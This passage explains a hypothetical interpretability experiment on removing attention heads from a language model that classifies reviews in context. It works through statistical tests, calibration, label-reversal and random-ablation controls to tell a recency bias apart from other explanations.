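The gain shrinks from 5 points to 4 on new reviews, as expected after a search. In outcome A, the removal corrects 144 answers and spoils 64, so the gain is 5.5 standard errors. In outcome B, it corrects 200 and spoils 120, so the gain is 4.5 standard errors. Chance is unlikely to explain either result.

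The saved margins are already enough to tell the two outcomes apart. In outcome A, removing the heads helps on negative reviews and hurts on positive ones. By the formula above, it would lower overall accuracy if more than 69% of the reviews were positive. Calibration alone raises the intact model's accuracy to 80.0%, and removing the heads as well doesn't raise it further. Mean ablation doesn't help either, so the heads' harmful effect is constant across these prompts.

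The bias could still be a label bias or a recency bias. Removing the heads lowers the average margin by 0.39 when a positive demonstration comes last and raises it by 0.36 when a negative one does. Half the difference between these changes gives the heads' push towards the last label, about 0.375. Half their sum gives a push towards "positive" of only 0.015. Outcome A is therefore a recency bias, which takes 10,000 extra prompts to establish. Calibrating each order separately would correct it without removing any heads.

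In outcome B, the gain is similar in both classes, persists under calibration and mean ablation, and comes with a higher AUC. A shift in the threshold can't explain this, but regularisation, a copying shortcut or another task still could, so this outcome needs further testing.

The experimenter next reverses the labels in the demonstrations, using 4,000 prompts. Removing the heads raises accuracy against the true labels from 61.0% to 64.6%. This gain of 3.6 points is no larger than the gain with correct demonstrations, although a copying shortcut should have made it much larger. With about 16% of outcomes changing, each gain has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the test could have missed a small increase in the gain but not a large one.

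The next step is to disrupt 19 random sets of three heads from the same layers, which takes 38,000 prompts. On the new reviews, this lowers accuracy by 0.4 points on average, and the best set raises it by 0.9. Disrupting the chosen heads raises accuracy more than disrupting any of the 19 random sets. Disrupting the model doesn't help in general, which is evidence against regularisation.

The last step is to test the model on ten other tasks, with 2,000 questions each, when it is intact, when the chosen heads are removed, and when each of five of the random sets is removed. This takes 140,000 prompts. Suppose that in outcome B, removing a random set lowers accuracy by about 0.5 points on every task. Removing the chosen heads does the same on nine tasks but lowers accuracy by 7 points on questions about a supplied document. If 15% of answers switch between right and wrong, this loss is about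 8 standard errors. The experimenter would conclude that the heads serve another task, and could check this by amplifying them instead of removing them, which should raise accuracy on the document questions and lower it on the reviews.

If none of the ten tasks showed a special loss, the result would be inconclusive, because the heads might only add noise or they might help with a task outside the ten.
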